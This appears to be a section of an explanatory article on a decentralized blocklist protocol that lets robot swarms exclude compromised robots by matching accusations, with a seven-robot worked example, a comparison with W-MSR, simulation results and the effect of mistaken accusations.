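### From accusations to a blocklist

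The Decentralized Blocklist Protocol, described in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, also removes accusers and targets in pairs, but the robots work out the pairs only after they have shared their accusations. The protocol assumes that an honest robot never accuses another honest robot, so in every accusation at least one of the two robots, the accuser or the target, is compromised.

Boston University lists search and rescue as an intended use of the protocol. A robot reports where it is and what it has found, and its peers check whether the report is physically possible. An example in the protocol's paper has seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, following a moving object. Robots 1 and 6 are compromised and send false sightings. Robot 0 drives to the place robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses robot 1. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. Robot 3 can see the real object, so it accuses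 both compromised robots.

Drawn as lines between robots, the four accusations form a chain, with robots 2 and 4 left out:

0 — 1 — 3 — 6 — 5

Each robot now looks for a maximum matching, the largest set of lines that share no robot. It then blocks the robots at both ends of each line in the matching. In the chain, a matching can contain at most two lines, and there are three ways to choose them.

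| Lines chosen | Robots blocked | Healthy robots among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 and 3–6 | 0, 1, 3, 6 | 0 and 3 |
| 0–1 and 5–6 | 0, 1, 5, 6 | 0 and 5 |
| 1–3 and 5–6 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 3 and 5 |

All three block both compromised robots. The two chosen lines share no robots and each has a compromised robot on it, so together they must include the only two compromised robots. The robots all use the same algorithm, so they all pick the same lines, which in the paper's example are 0–1 and 3–6.

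False accusations gain the attacker very little. If robot 1 also accuses robots 2 and 4, the drawing has two more lines, but robot 1 can still appear in only one chosen pair. Robot 1 may change which healthy robot the others block along with it, but it can't make them block a second. F compromised robots can put at most F healthy ones on the list.

Every compromised robot can be blocked only if each group of compromised robots is linked by accusations to at least as many different healthy robots as the group has members (Hall's marriage condition). If robots 0 and 5 had noticed nothing, only the lines 1–3 and 3–6 would exist. Both involve robot 3, so the matching could use only one of them, and one compromised robot would not be blocked.

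### Connections and tests with hundreds of robots

The accusations also have to reach every robot, even if compromised robots don't pass them on. This requires the network to be (F + 1)-connected, meaning that it stays connected after losing any F robots. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* compares this with W-MSR, a standard method in which robots repeatedly average their neighbours' values after discarding the F highest and F lowest.

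| | Blocklist protocol | W-MSR |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity needed | F + 1 | 2F + 1 |
| With two compromised robots | 3 | 5 |
| With 100 compromised robots | 101 | 201 |
| Honest observers needed to spread new information | 1 | F + 1 |
| Must the designer choose F in advance? | No | Yes |

Robots that move don't need all these connections at every moment, as long as honest robots can eventually pass each accusation on to all the others. If some accusations never arrive, robots may end up with different blocklists.

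The protocol's tests used simulated wheeled robots with a radio range of four metres.

| Task | Healthy robots | Compromised robots | False messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a moving object | 200 | 100 | Invented sightings |
| Synchronising clocks | 100 | 45 | Times 1,000 steps ahead |
| Estimating positions | 120 | 50 | Positions off by up to 20 metres in each direction |

In the first two tasks, the healthy robots had blocked every compromised one after about 400 time steps. Until then the attack worked, and clock errors rose to 1,000 steps. In the third task, position errors also returned to normal once the attackers were on the list. W-MSR failed in the first two tasks and does not apply to the third. When the designers set F to the true number of attackers, the robots could not maintain enough connections for information to spread. When they set it lower, the attackers kept their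 influence.

These tests are much larger than most in this field, but they excluded robots' sightings rather than shutting the robots down. When Hall's condition holds, the blocklist contains one healthy robot for every compromised one, which in the first task means 100 of the 200 healthy robots. Those robots kept moving and passing messages while the others ignored their sightings. If the same list were used to shut robots down, 200 of the 300 would stop.

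### One honest mistake

The accusation rules in these tests relied on physical limits, such as how fast an object can move, and on simulated sensors that supported them. A real robot with a dirty lens could fail to see an object right next to it and accuse an honest peer. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* leaves such mistakes to future work, but the seven-robot example shows the effects they can have.

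Suppose robot 2 wrongly accuses robot 4. The line 2–4 shares no robot with the chain, so the matching grows to three lines. The group then blocks six of its seven robots, including four of the five healthy ones.

Suppose instead that robot 0 wrongly accuses robot 3. The largest matching still has two lines, but it can now be 0–3 and 5–6. That choice blocks robots 0, 3, 5 and 6, three of which are healthy, and leaves robot 1, which is compromised, off the list. Whether this happens depends only on which of several equally large matchings the algorithm finds. A single wrong accusation therefore breaks the guarantee that every compromised robot ends up on the list.

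The protocol also keeps accusations indefinitely, so false ones accumulate as they did in the early sensor schemes. At one false accusation every eight hours, the warehouse fleet would average three in the first day. An expiry time would slow the build-up, but it would also release compromised robots that had stopped misbehaving for a while.

The matching is still useful to the operator as a warning. If honest robots never made mistakes, three accusations with no robot in common would prove that at least three robots were compromised. In practice, honest robots do make mistakes, so the number of compromised robots plus the number of mistaken accusations must be at least three. If the operator chose the threshold assuming two compromised robots and few mistakes, three such accusations within an hour are a good reason to inspect the fleet, even if no target has received five votes.
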